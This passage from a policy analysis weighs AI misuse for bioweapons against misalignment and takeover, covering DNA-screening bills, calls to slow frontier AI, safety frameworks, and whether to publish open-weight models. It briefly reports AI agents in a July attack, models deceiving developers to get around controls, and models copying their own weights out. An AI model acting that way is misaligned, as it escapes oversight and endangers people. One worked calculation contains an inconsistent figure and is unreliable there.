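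| White House policy | Suppliers to federally funded life scientists | Issued in November, fully in force in October 2027 |

Senators Tom Cotton (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat) proposed S. 3741 four months before the letter. It would direct the Commerce Department to require screening of orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* lists fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* adds that the bill provides for audits and adversarial tests of suppliers' systems. The House bill, H.R. 10197, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee when it was introduced, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)*.

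H.R. 3029, the bill that got furthest, is the weakest. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) research better screening tools and develop best practices with industry, at a cost of up to $5 million a year for five years. This could make screening more accurate, but the bill would not require any supplier to screen. In the House debate, recorded in the Congressional Record's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2026), Brian Babin, who managed the bill on the floor, said it created no "new regulatory regime". The House Science Committee's *H.R. 3029, the Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* promotes it as "biosecurity without regulation".

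The White House went further than Congress. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the policy of 5 November, which came out 15 months late. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences must buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from certified suppliers. NIST will test the screening systems, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

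Privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals fall outside the policy. Suppliers may choose to screen everyone's orders, but they are not required to. A future president could revise the policy, and NIST's work depends on its budget. NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills that would make screening mandatory early in its next term, since any bill not passed before the present Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse. An analyst estimating the risk from small groups should therefore not assume that the screening the letter asked for is already in place.

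### The calls to pace frontier development

After July's attack on Hugging Face, AI companies faced more pressure to restrain their own work. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of its training for two weeks. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) lists three steps from the essay: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

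To address misuse, Amodei also wanted to ban using AI to produce biological weapons and to ban companies from letting their users do so, according to Enikos's Greek report on a *New York Times* analysis. But a slowdown would do more about misalignment than about misuse, because it would delay the more capable systems that a takeover probably requires.

Suppose that slowing AI by a year would cause 100,000 deaths (an invented number) by delaying new medicines. To save as many lives in expectation, the extra year would have to lower the total chance of a takeover that killed everyone by 1 in 80,000 (100,000 ÷ 8 billion). For someone who accepts Carlsmith's 5 per cent, that is only a four-thousandth of the risk. Someone who puts the total chance at 1 in 100,000 could not justify the delay this way even if it removed the risk completely.

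On these figures, preventing attacks by lone actors would not justify the delay. In Righetti's model, more capable AI raises expected deaths from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, so a one-year delay would prevent about 12,000. Roughly converting his medians to means gives about 50,000, which is still too few to justify the delay. DNA screening costs much less, so preventing even a few thousand expected deaths a year can make it worthwhile. How a government ranks the two risks therefore matters a great deal when it decides on a slowdown, but hardly at all when it decides on screening.

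Agreement on a slowdown was also harder to reach. ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety and security. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Suppliers that already screen would lose little from the law they asked Congress for, but a company that slows down can lose customers to one that does not. This partly explains the difference in support, which therefore does not show that AI executives fear misuse more.

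Government inspection has so far also depended on companies' cooperation. Semafor reports that Trump signed an executive order asking companies to voluntarily submit frontier models for safety inspections. Such inspections may not give evaluators enough access to a model's training and internal use to look for hidden aims, which is the best argument for placing evaluators inside the company.

### How frameworks and laws treat the two risks

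Companies and governments have written both risks into their rules. OpenAI has its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind has its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), and Anthropic has its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which it rewrote in February 2026. The European Commission published the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can follow to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The table gives the version of the RAISE Act that legislators first passed in June 2025, but later amendments brought the act closer to California's law.

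| Text | Misuse | Misalignment or loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices making known biological or chemical threats | A threshold for AI that improves itself; safeguards against a misaligned model |
| Google DeepMind | Uplift to actors with low to medium resources | A model capable of "significantly undermining human control" |
| Anthropic, 2025 version | Help for people with basic technical backgrounds | "Risks from models pursuing misaligned goals", once AI can automate some research |
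| EU code | "Significantly lowering the barriers to entry for malicious actors" | "Humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
| SB 53 | "Expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a weapon | A model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" |
| RAISE Act, first version | Creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | A model that commits what would be a crime "with no meaningful human intervention" |

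None of these texts ranks one risk above the other, but the companies' thresholds for misuse are easier to apply. An evaluator can recruit novices and measure how much a model helps them. Google DeepMind's threshold for misalignment requires judging whether a model could deceive its overseers, and the company has called its approach to this "exploratory". OpenAI tracks biological and cyber abilities fully, but placed a model's ability to undermine safeguards among subjects that needed more research. It may change that division, since Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its rules after the Hugging Face attack. The rules for misuse are more detailed mainly because the tests are better, and the extra detail does not show that a company considers misuse the larger danger.

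The laws also set thresholds much lower than a million deaths, so they would cover attacks far smaller than the epidemics in this comparison. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The first version of the RAISE Act set the number at 100 people.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life. Loss of control counts as such an incident only if it causes death or injury. It also counts if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, provided this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nobody reported an injury from the Hugging Face attack, and investigators found that the agents rarely seemed to be hiding from people. On a plain reading, California might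 not require developers to report a similar attack. A government worried mainly about misalignment would want to hear about such near misses, because it could be too late to act once someone has been injured.

The EU code comes closer because it treats a model copying its own parameters out of a company much like a person stealing them, and it calls for a report of either within five days. That makes sense, because investigators may not know at first which one happened.

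Promises to stop have proved fragile. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its framework dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and Semafor reported that February that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Amodei's call seven months later for companies to slow down together is consistent with this change. But the change also means that a threshold in one company's framework may not delay development while its competitors continue.

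The United Kingdom's AI Safety Institute kept working on misalignment after it was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The change seemed to rank misuse above misalignment, since the announcement emphasised the use of AI for weapons, cyberattacks and crimes such as fraud. The institute's projects are better evidence of its priorities than its name. It launched a programme to fund alignment research in July 2025, and in 2026 it tested whether OpenAI's models would attack targets outside their assignment.

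### Should developers publish powerful models?

The ranking matters most in the dispute over open-weight models, because different fears support opposite policies. A developer cannot take a model back after publishing its parameters.

*Small groups* are the strongest reason for restriction. Transformer quotes Amodei's concern that a powerful AI makes its intelligence available to "malicious (but otherwise average) people". A company that runs its own model can refuse such people, ban them or report them. Axios points out that anyone can adapt an open model in private, "outside any regulatory regime". Refusal training offers little protection when people can modify the model this way.

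The threat of biological weapons from states can be a reason to release AI models openly, because restricting them may hinder defenders while hardly affecting the attacker. Ngo argues in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* that military programmes have probably built most of the worst biological weapons. A state with such a programme will have capable AI whether or not anyone publishes a model. Scientists in other countries may lack it without an open model, which could help them develop vaccines and detect outbreaks.

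This argument assumes that defenders need the parameters themselves. A developer could instead give vetted health agencies and laboratories access to a closed model, as Wormuth's managed access would. That might provide most of the defensive benefit without giving small groups access. It would be less useful to a government that did not trust the developer or its home country.

Concentrated power is another reason for release, because managed access lets a few companies or governments decide who may use the best systems. Ngo offers a story, rather than a finding, in which people who fear small actors worry about decentralisation and people who fear large ones worry about centralisation. He suggests that American Democrats lean towards the first worry and Republicans towards the second, and he does not want AI safety to split along the same line.

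*Misalignment* adds reasons both for and against publishing models. When OpenAI understood what its agents had done in July, it deactivated the main model. Nobody could do that with a published model running on thousands of private computers, and many of the people running it would have no monitoring. On the other hand, outside researchers can examine an open model's internals for hidden aims, and they can check a developer's claims without its permission.

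A rough calculation shows how finely balanced the decision can be. All of these numbers are invented except the average of 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, which is Righetti's:

- Release raises the yearly chance of a lone-actor epidemic by 0.1 percentage points, which adds 0.001 × 2.5 million = 2,500 expected deaths.
- Attacks by states have a 0.1 per cent chance a year and would kill 10 million people, which makes 10,000 expected deaths. Open models improve defences enough to prevent 30 per cent of them, or 3,000.

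Release would then save 500 lives a year on balance. But if managed access could achieve most of the same improvement, and release prevented only a further 5 per cent of the deaths, the benefit of release would fall to 500 lives a year. The result would be a net loss of 2,000 lives a year. So the argument about states depends heavily on whether defenders have an alternative to open weights.

Misalignment could reverse either result. If release raised the yearly chance of a takeover by 1 in 10 million, it would add 800 expected deaths, turning the first saving of 500 into a loss of 300. If outside research lowered the chance by the same amount, the saving would grow to 1,300. Nobody can measure a change that small, so someone who ranks misalignment first by expected deaths cannot settle the question with this calculation and has to ask which models would plausibly be dangerous if nobody could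 withdraw them.

Fear of misalignment is mainly a reason not to publish models at or near the frontier. It is a strong reason against publishing the most capable model in existence but a weaker one against publishing an older model, because open models lag closed ones by about six months, which gives researchers some time to prepare. Fear of misuse by small groups does not fade in the same way, because a model that can help a novice make a virus can still do so long after better models appear.

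Comparing a new model with an existing open one, as Reflection did with Beam, is sound for a single decision but works badly as a general rule. Each developer could publish a model only slightly more capable than the last, and these small increases could add up to a large one. A regulator concerned about small groups would do better to measure each new model against a fixed baseline, such as what novices can do with the internet alone.
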